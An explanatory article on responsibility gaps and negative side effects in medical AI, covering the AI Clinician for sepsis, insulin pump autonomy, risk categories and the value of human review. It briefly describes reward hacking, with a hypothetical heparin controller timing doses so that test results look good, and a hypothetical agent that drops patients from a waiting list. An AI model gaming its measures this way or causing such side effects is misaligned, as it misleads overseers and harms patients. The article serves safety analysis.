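# Responsibility gaps and negative side effects when digital health systems gain scope and authority

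## What scope, authority and responsibility mean in digital health

Digital health systems are software, and devices run by software, that clinicians and patients use to diagnose, monitor or treat illness. They range from programs that store blood pressure readings to the controllers inside pacemakers, and in recent years have included machine-learning tools that recommend treatments. When one of these systems contributes to an injury, engineers want to know how the design allowed it, and patients, hospitals and courts want to know who should be held responsible. Some researchers in engineering, philosophy and law hold that both questions become harder to answer as the systems take on more work and act with less human approval.

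Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) wrote in *Artificial intelligence in health care* that the combination of high risk and strict regulation "has limited the scope and authority of digital health interventions", so clinicians had handed over little of their decision-making. Artificial intelligence could improve how clinicians interpret data and what they decide afterwards, but they weighed that benefit against "the widening of responsibility gaps and the additional risk of negative side-effects". A responsibility gap exists when harm occurs and no person meets the normal conditions for moral blame. A negative side effect is harm that a system, while pursuing its set goal, causes to something the goal leaves out. The paper supports its claims with argument and one worked example rather than a count of incidents. The example is the AI Clinician, a research system from Imperial College London that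 recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening organ failure that follows infection.

Their examples of the older pattern are infusion pumps, pacemakers and surgical robots. A nurse sets the rate at which an infusion pump delivers a drug, and the software holds that rate. A pacemaker's software times electrical pulses to the heart within limits that a cardiologist has programmed. In both cases engineers can specify in advance nearly everything the software should do, so its behaviour is predictable. Surgical robots also fit the pattern, but because the surgeon controls the tools directly. According to *Convergence of need technology and culture driving the era of physical AI*, most surgical robots cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still leave the surgeon to choose, carry out and watch every movement. These robots filter out hand tremor or keep the instruments out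 of certain zones. A smaller group can follow a fixed program to tie a knot or drill bone once the surgeon has supplied all the parameters.

Habli and colleagues think these limits were necessary at the time, because they left a qualified person to interpret a patient's changing condition and circumstances. The limits also made it easier to assign blame. Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) observe in *Mind the Gaps* that when a traditional engineered system hurts someone, people can usually hold the manufacturer, the operator or the user morally responsible. This is because nobody has handed a decision to the machine, its behaviour follows human intentions fairly directly, and people can mostly understand its internal workings.

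### Scope and authority

Scope and authority, which the 2020 claim pairs, are different properties of a system. Scope is the range of tasks, patients, settings and data the system covers. Authority is which actions it may choose and how far its output takes effect without a person deciding.

Regulators already have terms for describing scope. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) is a voluntary group of device regulators from around the world. Its *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) suggests that a manufacturer's statement of intended use cover the medical purpose, the disease, the patients, the users, the place of use, the contraindications, and the software's inputs and outputs. A change in any of these is a change of scope. Under the same guidance, two otherwise identical products count as distinct devices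 if their makers intend them for different contexts.

A system's authority depends on whether it can act without permission and how many actions it can choose from, and it can have much of one and little of the other. A pacemaker delivers each pulse without anyone's permission, and *A Review of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in Transformed Health Ecosystems* lists implanted devices among autonomous systems, but a pacemaker has very few actions to choose from. The AI Clinician has more, but a clinician must order any treatment it recommends before the patient receives it. For each four-hour window, it uses 48 variables from the patient's record to recommend one of 25 dose combinations, made up of five levels of intravenous fluid and five levels of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure.

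Insulin pumps show how scope and authority can grow separately. In June 2018 the FDA approved Tandem Diabetes Care's t:slim X2 pump, with a feature called Basal-IQ, for people aged six and over. The algorithm projected the wearer's glucose level 30 minutes ahead, stopped the insulin if the projection was dangerously low, and restarted delivery once glucose began to rise (Healio, 2018). FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* likewise describes the system as able to suspend delivery when the predicted value falls below a set threshold.

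In December 2019 the FDA authorised a successor, Control-IQ. Its letter lets this software increase, decrease and suspend basal insulin (the steady background supply) and give correction boluses (single extra doses) when it predicts that glucose will go too high. The software's authority had grown from withholding insulin to adding it, but it was authorised for a narrower group of patients than Basal-IQ. Control-IQ was at first only for people with type 1 diabetes aged 14 and over, according to the copy of the FDA record kept by Innolitics, a consultancy.

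Tandem Diabetes Care (2025) later announced clearance of a version called Control-IQ+ for adults with type 2 diabetes. The enhancements it mentions, wider ranges of body weight and total daily insulin, are also changes in scope. A competing product, Insulet's SmartAdjust software, is a clearer example because the regulator extended the use of an existing technology. In August 2024, after reviewing a 13-week study of 289 adults with type 2 diabetes, the FDA expanded the software's indications from type 1 diabetes in people aged two and over to include type 2 diabetes in adults. The software still adjusted insulin automatically from glucose readings, as it had before.

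### From advice to autonomy

Authority is a matter of degree. Burton and colleagues describe a spectrum of systems. Advisory systems are at the lower end, where people delegate some or most of the reasoning but a human remains responsible for carrying out the action. At the upper end, people delegate both the reasoning and the action. An advisory system recommends something that a clinician accepts or rejects. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right* gives the example of a tool that labels a photographed skin lesion benign or malignant. The doctor looks at both the picture and the label before making the diagnosis. An autonomous system's decision takes effect without a clinician approving that case.

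IMDRF divides the spectrum into four degrees in its 2025 document:

- Non-autonomous output helps a user who is making a decision.
- Supervised output affects care without anyone having to approve it, but a user watches and can intervene or stop the device.
- Conditionally autonomous output takes effect alone only in certain cases. The document's example is software that filters out normal findings by itself and sends abnormal ones to a clinician.
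- Autonomous output affects the next clinical step with no user intervention.

Every degree above the first counts as autonomous rather than advisory, which is a lower threshold than the everyday sense of "autonomous" might suggest. Supervision differs from approval because being able to stop a machine doesn't mean a person has agreed to each thing it does.

Other schemes divide the spectrum into more levels. Shujaat (2026), in *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, proposes levels from 0 to 5 and records decision authority separately from scope, termed the "clinical operating domain" (the validated boundary of setting, patients and procedures). Up to Level 2, the software informs a dentist, who approves or rejects its output. The important change comes at Level 3, where the dentist starts a task and the system performs it within fixed bounds,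 with checkpoints before anything irreversible. One example is a robot that guides an implant drill along an approved path. Shujaat presents the scheme as conceptual and says that nobody has yet validated it empirically.

Shujaat also assigns levels to functions rather than whole devices, since one product may read scans at one level and execute a procedure at another. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* similarly recommends reporting separately what a clinical robot can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the workflow runs without input, and who sets goals and approves high-risk actions. A hospital can learn little about who decides what from the label "semi-autonomous" alone.

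### Ranking software by risk

Regulators also need to know how much is at stake if the software is wrong. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) places software in one of four categories, from I (lowest impact) to IV (highest), based on how much its output matters to the healthcare decision and how serious the patient's condition is. The FDA reproduces this scale on its website.

| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives clinical management | Output informs clinical management |
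|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Output used to treat or diagnose leads to immediate or near-term action. Output used to drive management guides the next test or treatment, for instance by flagging early signs of disease. Output used only to inform sets out options or gathers data, and does not trigger prompt action. A condition is critical when accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or other serious deterioration. In a serious condition, treatment is still important but usually less urgent, so the user has a chance to detect a bad recommendation.

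Software that analyses brain images to guide treatment of an acute stroke belongs in Category IV, because the choice between treatments is urgent and a wrong one can be disastrous. A program that helps a clinician diagnose an irregular heartbeat is in Category II, and one that stores old blood pressure readings for later review is in Category I. The AI Clinician would fall in Category III by these definitions, since it aids treatment in a critical condition but a doctor still orders the treatment.

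Scope affects the category. If a manufacturer says that its software suits several conditions, the software takes the highest category that applies, and any change to the stated use requires a fresh assessment. The category also depends on the user. The forum puts a calculator that helps diabetic patients work out a bolus of insulin in Category II. It also says that software that lay users use for a serious condition without professional support should be treated as software for a critical condition. Under that rule, a version of the calculator without such support would move up to Category III.

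The scale is a weaker guide to authority, because it puts the stroke software in the top category whether or not a doctor approves the treatment that follows. The 2014 scale also leaves out software that drives a hardware device, so it covers the bolus calculator but not Control-IQ, which runs a pump. The forum's 2025 document covers software inside hardware and treats degree of autonomy as a separate feature. It supplements the older scale, and neither is a binding classification.

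### Four senses of responsibility

"Responsible" is at least as ambiguous as "autonomous". *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates four senses of the word, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A short case, based on an error that Habli and colleagues raise as a possibility, shows how they differ. An advisory tool for sepsis works from the electronic record, which cannot capture every fluid loss. It recommends more fluid for a patient who is already overloaded with fluid. The doctor on duty accepts the recommendation, and the extra fluid injures the patient.

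Causal responsibility is the broadest sense. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause, whether or not it was the main one, if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. Here the doctor's order qualifies, as does the tool's recommendation, assuming the doctor would not otherwise have given the fluid. The designers' choice of inputs probably qualifies too.

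Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position, and it exists before anything goes wrong. The doctor has a duty to examine the patient, the manufacturer has duties concerning testing and warnings, and the deployer (the hospital that put the tool into use) has duties concerning training. The tool has a task but no duties, because on this account software is neither a legal person nor a moral agent.

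Legal responsibility means liability to be punished or to pay compensation. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, the most common way to establish it is a negligence claim, in which the patient must show that someone owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a harm of the kind the duty covers. A court could find the doctor, the manufacturer, both or neither liable.

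Moral responsibility has a weaker form, attributability, and a stronger form, accountability. The injury is attributable to the doctor if the doctor helped cause it, could practically have done otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the result. These are the control and epistemic conditions, which are unmet in a responsibility gap. Accountability also requires that the doctor fell short of a moral duty or of the care owed to others, and so deserves blame. If the doctor had time to examine the patient and did not bother, the injury is attributable to the doctor and the doctor is accountable for it. If the doctor instead noticed the swelling, but judged that dangerously low blood pressure was the greater threat and gave the fluid for that reason, the injury would still be attributable to the doctor. The doctor could fairly be asked to explain the decision, but blame might be out of place.

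The senses of responsibility are related but distinct. For Porter and colleagues, causing a harm is necessary for liability and for moral attributability, and attributability is necessary for accountability, but neither condition is sufficient. An employer may have to pay for an employee's mistake without deserving any blame for it. *The impact of digital health technologies on moral responsibility* (2024) reviewed 34 articles and found that they often equated moral responsibility with liability or accountability without clear justification.

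Habli and colleagues use "moral responsibility" and "moral accountability" interchangeably and set legal liability aside. Their responsibility gap therefore concerns who deserves blame. Burton and colleagues use a separate term, the liability gap, for cases in which an injured person cannot get compensation from anyone who made or used the system. An insurance fund could close the liability gap without closing the responsibility gap.

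The 2020 sentence makes two claims about what happens as digital health systems gain scope and authority. The first is that more harm will occur for which nobody fully meets the conditions of moral blame. The second is that these systems will bring a greater risk of damage that their designers never ruled out in the specification, because of a semantic gap between what people intend a system to do and what its specification requires. Both claims describe a trend, so a single bad outcome cannot establish either of them. Scope and authority can grow separately, so either claim could hold for one but not the other.

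## How an incomplete goal produces side effects

Engineers build software to a specification, which for a system that learns from data includes its inputs, its possible actions and the score it has to raise. The semantic gap arises because the specification leaves out much of what people intend the system to do. A hospital that installs a tool for treating sepsis wants its patients to recover without new injuries. Software can't use that goal directly, so designers replace it with a measure they can compute. If that measure omits a certain kind of harm, the software isn't designed to avoid it.

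Any complex piece of engineering has a gap of this sort, and engineers usually narrow it by reviewing requirements and testing in the field. Burton and colleagues trace the wider gap in autonomous systems, among which they count advisory ones, to three root causes:

- **A complex setting.** Nobody can list in advance every situation that will arise on a ward. In sepsis care new drugs and new bacteria appear, specialists disagree about best practice, and the bedside nurse who controls the infusions has some freedom to depart from the doctor's plan.
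- **A complex system.** Learning software is hard to inspect, may change with use and has only partial data about its surroundings.
- **The transfer of decisions.** While a doctor decides, the specification can leave a good deal to the doctor's judgement. Once software does most of the deciding, someone has to write down what that judgement consisted of.

Wider scope mainly makes the setting more complex, and greater authority transfers more decisions, so either could widen the gap without the other.

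Burton and colleagues think machine learning only moves the problem. The software learns from examples, so nobody has to write out rules, but the engineers must now show that the learned behaviour matches the intention. They still have no complete statement of that intention to check it against.

In practice, developers ask less of the system. The AI Clinician, for example, deals only with fluids and vasopressors, takes in fewer kinds of information than a doctor does and leaves the final decision to the doctor. According to Burton and colleagues, such restrictions may reduce the system's benefit, and leaving the decision to the doctor can fail as a safeguard if busy clinicians stop questioning the advice. Because these restrictions limit the system's scope and authority, a developer who relaxes them has to deal with whatever part of the gap they were covering.

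### Side effects and related failures

The engineering idea of a negative side effect comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016). In their example, a robot is rewarded for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because the reward depends only on the box. A goal that mentions only one part of the environment "may implicitly express indifference" to the rest, even though the designer never chose to sacrifice the vase. Amodei and colleagues expect such effects to be bad on average, since people have often already arranged their surroundings roughly as they like them.

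The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but may not be able to foresee every other kind of damage. Amodei and colleagues therefore consider general penalties, and the problems they find also apply in medicine. A penalty on any change from the starting state would make the robot resist changes it didn't cause, and in a patient it would count recovery as damage. Penalizing differences from what would have happened had the system done nothing is better, but doing nothing can itself cause harm. Their example is someone carrying a heavy box who suddenly stops, and abruptly stopping a vasopressor is a fair medical equivalent. A third approach starts from a policy already known to be safe and looks for improvements on it.

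Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) adapted these ideas for clinicians in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*. They list eleven safety issues, grouped by how soon they expected each to matter. The short-term group includes opaque predictions and software that gives an answer when it has too little information. The medium-term group includes self-fulfilling predictions, as when a system forecasts a poor outcome for certain cancer patients, who then receive palliative care and die as predicted. Negative side effects are in the long-term group, which concerns systems that act by themselves and keep learning. In their example, an autonomous ventilator uses settings that keep a patient's oxygen level up in the short term but damage the lungs in the long term.

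The other running example is a system that controls an infusion of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Too little heparin allows clots and too much causes bleeding, so staff try to keep a clotting time called the aPTT within a set range. A system rewarded for time spent in that range might manage the infusion so closely that the patient's other medicines arrive late. The delay is a side effect, because the system achieves what its designers wanted for clotting but disrupts other care that they left out of its goal.

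Reward hacking is different because the system raises its score without achieving the intended goal. The heparin controller might give a pulse of the drug just before each blood test, so that every reading looks good even though clotting is poorly controlled between tests. Unsafe exploration is harm done while the system is learning. For example, the controller might try dangerously large doses to find out how quickly they work. In distributional shift, the goal may be sound, but the system is used on patients or in conditions unlike those in its training data. Challen and colleagues cite a model for predicting acute kidney injury that gave more false alarms over the years as the condition became less common.

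The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Designers can deal with a known side effect by adding the missing quantity to the goal, but that won't help when a system is used on an unfamiliar kind of patient. The categories can overlap, though. The ventilator example could also be described as a poor proxy, with short-term oxygen levels standing in for the health of the lungs.

Challen and colleagues regarded the whole long-term group as "merely theoretical in medicine" in 2019, although researchers had seen such behaviour in test environments.

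### A worked example with doses

A wider range of actions can make an incomplete goal harmful. Suppose that a drug at dose d has a measured benefit of 8d − d², but also does harm of d², in the same units, that no test or record detects. The true value of the dose is then 8d − 2d². The system gives the permitted dose with the highest measured benefit, and its designers set the maximum dose.

| Maximum dose (and dose chosen) | Measured benefit | Unmeasured harm | True value |
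|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 0 |

Measured benefit rises until d = 4, so the system chooses the largest dose allowed, up to that point. True value peaks at d = 2, where a slightly larger dose would add as much harm as benefit. Raising the maximum dose from 2 to 4 increases measured benefit from 12 to 16 but reduces true value from 8 to 0. Staff who monitored only measured benefit would think the system had improved. Raising the maximum above 4 would not change the dose, because measured benefit falls beyond that point.

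Wider scope can do damage even if the maximum stays the same. Suppose the hospital extends the system to frail patients, for whom the hidden harm is twice as great, at 2d². With the maximum still at 2, the score remains 12, but the true value for these patients is 4.

The numbers are invented, and the result assumes that harm grows faster than benefit as the dose rises, the score omits harm entirely, the system follows the score exactly, and nobody can step in. If the designers could measure the harm and subtract it from the score, the system would choose d = 2 even if they allowed higher doses.

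More authority can also improve the outcome. Raising the maximum from 1 to 2 raises the true value from 6 to 8. A new kind of action can also help, if it scores higher than the existing options. Suppose the maximum is 4 and the system may now use a second drug instead, whose best dose scores 18 and does hidden harm of 3. The system will switch, because the first drug scores only 16, and the true value will rise from 0 to 15. If the second drug scored only 15 with the same harm, its true value would be 12, but the system would stay with the first drug and the true value would remain 0.

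*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) describes a case in which extra options helped. The researchers trained a system on intensive care records to decide only when to intubate, which means putting a patient on a breathing tube. It recommended intubation noticeably more often than clinicians did, because it had learned to recognise patients who needed more care and intubation was the only care it could give. When the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to its options, the overuse disappeared. Narrow authority caused the problem in this case, so it would be a mistake to always keep a system's options few.

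### How the AI Clinician arrives at a dose

The AI Clinician is a good test of these ideas because its developers published its design in detail. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes how they built it using reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns which actions lead to the highest total reward. The software learned entirely from old records, without experimenting on patients.

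The developers started with 17,083 intensive care admissions for sepsis at one Boston teaching hospital. For each admission, they took up to 72 hours of data around the estimated onset and divided it into four-hour windows. They averaged repeated measurements such as heart rate within each window and added up quantities such as urine output, so that each window had one value for each of the 48 variables. A clustering algorithm then sorted the windows into 750 groups with similar values. Each group is a "state", and the software treats all patients in the same state as equivalent.

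Next they coded the treatment in each window as one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor dose levels. For each drug, the lowest of the five levels is no drug, and the other four are quartiles of the doses that doctors had used. They counted how often patients in each state who received each combination moved to each of the other states, and turned the counts into probabilities. They left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times.

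The algorithm received a reward only at the end of a patient's record, +100 for survival and −100 for death. Survival was judged at 90 days or at hospital discharge. The algorithm used the probabilities and rewards to calculate which combination had the highest expected return in each state, assuming it would also make the best choice in every later window. To advise on a new patient, the software finds the state closest to the patient's current 48 values and looks up the combination for that state.

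The developers tested the AI Clinician on 79,073 admissions in a second American database. It would have given vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% in the patients' actual care, and less fluid on average.

The reward depends only on whether the patient survives. It is +100 for a patient who goes home with permanently damaged kidneys, the same as for one who recovers fully. If heavier use of vasopressors saved lives but left more survivors with lasting injuries, the score would reflect only the lives saved. This is the clearest way the AI Clinician could produce a negative side effect in the strict sense, though it is an inference from the design, not an observed harm.

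The developers had a good reason to make survival the goal. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues answered critics who wanted the system to aim for a target blood pressure in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They pointed to trials in which treatments that improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels had led to worse survival. Doctors often give too much fluid to make the numbers look better. A goal of survival avoids the mistake of the hypothetical ventilator, but it counts all survivors the same.

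### What the records leave out

Habli and colleagues are more concerned with what the AI Clinician can't take into account. In their example, it recommends more fluid for a patient who already has too much, which they trace to unrecorded fluid losses through the skin and breath.

A record that misses fluid losses makes patients seem to hold more fluid than they do, so it isn't obvious why the system would recommend too much. Perhaps it learned from patients who, on average, had lost a lot of unrecorded fluid and needed it replaced. A patient who loses much less than average would have the same recorded values, so the system would recommend the same amount of fluid, which would be too much. It could equally recommend too little for a patient who loses more than most.

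This failure belongs to the semantic gap, but it isn't a side effect as Amodei and colleagues define the term. A death from fluid overload would lower the system's score, so the goal covers that harm, but the system lacks the information it needs to avoid it. More complete records would help with this problem, but not with injuries that a survival score doesn't measure.

The system also makes little use of a patient's history. It uses a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action taken. Two patients in the same state get the same advice, even if one has been improving since yesterday and the other has just collapsed. Habli and colleagues warn that the system could therefore recommend sudden changes in vasopressor dose that go against usual practice. Burton and colleagues add that doctors tend to change these doses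 little from hour to hour, and that this may be good for patients.

The 48 variables include some history, such as fluids already given and the overall fluid balance. But the clustering step compresses all 48 into one of 750 labels, which must lose a good deal of detail. Inertia also may not always be good. Habli and colleagues list it among the human weaknesses that a system reviewing every patient every four hours might correct.

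### What later studies found

In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues stressed that the AI Clinician was a proof of concept and far from ready for use on patients. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), which rebuilt the system on newer data from the same source, reported criticism that the system's advice often differs from bedside clinicians' best understanding. The advice could still be right, since the system was meant to improve on current practice, but the disagreement makes the quality of the supporting evidence more important.

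Gottesman and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's developers, had examined that kind of evidence in 2018. In similar sepsis data, they found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of these patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died anyway, so the algorithm rated the rarely tried option above the one with known bad results. The groupings were also unstable. When the researchers sorted patients into 100 states and repeated the sorting from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the first on only about 26% of treatment choices.

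Scoring a policy on old records proved just as unreliable. The usual method gives weight to patients whose doctors did what the policy would have done. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 met that condition throughout their stay. One version of the method ranked a policy of never treating anyone above all the others, because the patients who had received neither drug were the healthiest to begin with.

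The AI Clinician is partly protected against the first of these problems because its developers limited it to treatments that doctors used fairly often. This resembles improving on a policy already known to be safe. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the clinicians in the data had chosen the recommended treatment. In the other 237, 5% or fewer had chosen it, so there is less evidence for those recommendations.

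Staying close to what doctors did creates a different problem, because the records don't include their reasons. In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, Ren and Liao (2026) tested another sepsis model, trained on the same Boston database to reproduce doctors' doses. They changed only the lactate level in real patient records. Lactate is a blood measure that rises as septic shock gets worse, and guidelines call for more treatment as it rises. The model's combined dose of fluid and vasopressor instead fell to about 15% below its starting level at moderate to high lactate, then partly recovered at the extremes. This model still did better on the two standard scores than the researchers' own model, whose doses rose with lactate.

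Ren and Liao suggest that many of the patients with very high lactate were dying and their doctors had withdrawn treatment to keep them comfortable. The model would then have copied the withdrawal as if it were a treatment for high lactate. This explanation is plausible but not proven, because the database has no label showing when the aim of care changed. Changing lactate alone also creates some combinations of values that real patients may never have. The AI Clinician's developers had foreseen the danger of learning from withdrawn treatment and excluded patients who died soon after their vasopressors were stopped. Side effects are generally difficult to prevent because, as with this precaution, someone has to think of the problem beforehand.

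The four-hour window has drawn the most criticism. Komorowski and colleagues conceded that it was "quite coarse" and called it a compromise with the available data. Others still used it. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) list 13 studies of this kind, 11 of which used four-hour steps. When they compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same patients, the one-hour and two-hour steps did best overall, although the ranking varied with the training method and the comparison relied on past patient records.

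Long windows can also reverse cause and effect. Suppose a nurse sees a high glucose reading at ten past one and raises the insulin at twenty past. Researchers commonly match each treatment with measurements from the window before it, so that readings taken after a decision aren't treated as reasons for it. The insulin increase then appears to be a response to that morning's glucose levels, and the high reading appears to be a result of the increase. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) found this reversal among real intensive care patients on insulin in over 70% of the cases where a reading and the response to it fell in the same window.

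Frost and colleagues then trained three kinds of learning algorithm on data from 30 simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. Every system trained on four-hour windows did worse than the simulated clinician whose decisions it had learned from, and up to 60% worse than systems trained on the original timings. Yet standard scoring on the windowed data predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the baseline. The experiment concerned insulin rather than sepsis, and Frost and colleagues acknowledge that their simple simulator may exaggerate the loss. It is still the most direct evidence here that a design choice made for convenience can worsen a system's performance while hiding the loss. Of the 50 healthcare studies they reviewed, only three had tested a system prospectively on people.

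There is less evidence about wider scope. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a review of reinforcement learning in healthcare, summarises an assessment of whether the AI Clinician could move from intensive care to the emergency department. By the sixth hour, fewer than 1% of patients there had complete data, and 49% received no treatment. The system's goal would have been the same, so this is an example of distributional shift, not side effects. It still shows that extending a system to an earlier stage of the same illness can remove the information it depends on.

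### Cost as a stand-in for need

The sepsis research relies on simulations and old records, but another case involved software already in wide use in routine American healthcare. Health systems used an algorithm to select patients with complex needs for programmes that offered extra help, such as additional nursing time. The algorithm ranked patients by predicted healthcare costs, on the reasoning that people who need more care cost more.

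*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) found that this reasoning failed for Black patients. Because of unequal access to care, less money was spent on them than on equally ill White patients, so the software gave them lower scores. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

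The fault was in choosing costs as the target. The algorithm predicted them accurately and did nothing like the heparin controller, which timed its doses to produce misleading blood test results. Amodei and colleagues discuss a related problem, Goodhart's law, in which a measure stops being a good guide once a system optimises it strongly. In this case the measure was a bad guide for one group from the start. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. Changing the goal in this way reduced the bias by 84% without reducing the software's scope or authority.

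### Language models and agents

The systems described so far choose from a short list of doses or produce a single ranking. Medical AI agents, many of them built on large language models, can plan several steps, look things up, use other software and remember earlier work. A hospital might ask such an agent to shorten a waiting list. The agent could do so by removing everyone who had missed a phone call, including some people who still needed care. This hypothetical example has the same structure as the robot and the vase, but with many more ways for things to go wrong. Designers can't examine every sequence of steps open to an agent the way they can examine all 25 dose combinations.

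Research on whether this happens in practice is at an early stage. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework*, reviewed 58 sources published up to June 2025, only 12 of which dealt with agents in the full sense. They concluded that taking many steps and using outside tools may amplify errors, because a mistake at one step carries over into the next. The leading risk theme combined safety, reliability and hallucination (the production of false statements), while side effects had no category of their own. The review counted how many sources discussed each risk, so it doesn't show how often agents cause harm or how serious that harm is.

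## How greater authority changes the harm an error can do

A wrong output harms nobody until a person or a machine acts on it. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) divides the route from error to injury into five stages. A weakness, such as poor data or a faulty software change, leads to a bad output, which a clinician may accept, question, delay or ignore. The clinician's response changes a test, a treatment or a referral, and that change may injure the patient.

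In 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya, a large language model made recommendations during consultations. Reviewers found an actively harmful recommendation in 115 of 1,469 consultations, but 48 of these recommendations (about 42%) did not appear in the final record. The tool also fully removed an existing risk in 118 consultations. A later cluster-randomised trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days and reported no serious adverse events related to the tool. A harmful recommendation may not injure anyone, even if it enters the record.

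If the model had been able to act by itself, no clinician could have left out those 48 recommendations. A simple formula gives a rough idea of how much it matters when an autonomous system removes the review stage.

### Counting harmful actions

Suppose a system makes n decisions, a share e of them are wrong, and people catch a share c of the wrong ones before they take effect. Then:

harmful actions = n × e × (1 − c)

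A system that makes 10,000 decisions with an error rate of 1% gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of those errors lets 20 through. Without a reviewer, all 100 take effect. The software is equally accurate in both cases, but removing the reviewer leads to five times as many harmful actions.

The comparison changes if the alternative is a clinician working without software. If clinicians get 2% of the same decisions wrong and nobody checks them, they take 200 harmful actions.

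| Who decides | Error rate | Share caught | Harmful actions per 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 2% | 0% | 200 |
| Software, with a reviewer | 1% | 80% | 20 |
| Software alone | 1% | 0% | 100 |

More authority can therefore reduce harm. On these invented figures, a hospital that replaces clinicians working alone with software working alone halves its harmful actions. A hospital that stops having its software reviewed increases them, unless it first cuts the software's error rate to 0.2%. Utah's prescription pilot widens the software's authority in stages, which is one way to avoid a sudden jump from 20 harmful actions to 100.

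The share of errors a reviewer catches varies, and it tends to fall when the software is usually right. If the reviewer caught only the 42% seen in the Kenyan records, 58 errors would get through instead of 20. Checking also takes time. Challen and colleagues call oversight "unscalable" when a system needs more monitoring than people can realistically give it. Their example is an insulin pump that can adjust the dose only if the wearer records every detail of what they eat.

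Authority can also raise n. A reviewer can check only so many decisions a day, so a hospital that drops the reviewer might let the software make 100,000 decisions instead of 10,000. The software would then take 1,000 harmful actions at the same error rate. Some of the extra patients might otherwise have had no treatment, and the formula leaves out their benefit.

The error count also leaves out severity, so a slightly late dose has the same weight as a fatal one. The 20 errors that get through will be milder than average if reviewers mostly catch glaring ones, such as a tenfold overdose, and worse than average if they mostly catch trivial ones.

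The formula also assumes that reviewers never do harm themselves. In the example, a reviewer who overrules 1% of the software's 9,900 correct decisions adds 99 harmful actions to the 20 missed errors. The total of 119 is more than the software produces alone. Review helps here only if the reviewer overrules fewer than about 0.8% of the correct decisions.

The most serious omission may be correlation between errors. Suppose each of the 10,000 decisions has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. The expected number of errors is 100, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10, and the total will nearly always fall between 70 and 130. Now suppose the software is normally perfect, but there is a 1% chance that a faulty update makes every decision wrong. The expected number is still 100, but the actual number is either zero or 10,000. A hospital that can handle 100 scattered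 errors a year may be unable to handle 10,000 at once.

Clinicians make correlated mistakes, for instance when they all follow the same bad guideline. But they differ in training and habits, so some will depart from it. Copies of the same software have the same fault, although this also means one good repair can fix them all.

### What changes when a system acts

When a system repeats a fault, the harm grows until someone notices. If a faulty system treats 500 patients a day and staff take six days to notice, it will have mistreated 3,000 people. A doctor reading the same faulty advice might have become suspicious on the first morning, and would have worked through the patients more slowly. But speed is often the reason for giving a system authority. For example, an insulin pump that stops delivery when it predicts dangerously low glucose can protect someone who is asleep.

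Some actions are also harder to undo than others. A clinician can delete a bad recommendation, but once insulin is under the skin, they can only treat its effects, for example with sugar. When Tandem's pumps progressed from withholding insulin to adding it, they became capable of errors that are harder to reverse. It therefore makes sense to judge a new power by the worst action it allows as well as by its error rate.

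A system's actions also change the data it later learns from. Challen and colleagues warn that self-fulfilling predictions can create a feedback loop in systems that update themselves often, because each predicted death becomes new evidence for the prediction. Advice can also start such a loop, but some doctors will ignore it, and their patients' recoveries will be evidence against the prediction. A system that applies its own decisions to every patient produces no such evidence unless its operators deliberately keep some variation in treatment.

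Failing safely also becomes harder when a system has more authority. Challen and colleagues recommend that a system refuse to make a prediction when it has low confidence or too little information. That works well for an advisory tool, because the doctor carries on without it, but an insulin pump that stops working leaves its wearer without insulin.

In 2024, a fault in an iPhone app put users of Tandem's t:slim X2 insulin pump at risk of losing their insulin supply. The pump ran Control-IQ, software that adjusts insulin automatically, and the app let people view the pump's data and control some of its functions. According to the FDA's notice *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7*, a version of the app released on 12 February could repeatedly crash and be restarted by the phone's operating system. Each restart led to more Bluetooth messages between the app and the pump, which could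 drain the pump's battery and shut it down earlier than the user expected. Without insulin, a person with diabetes can develop ketoacidosis, a build-up of acids in the blood that can kill.

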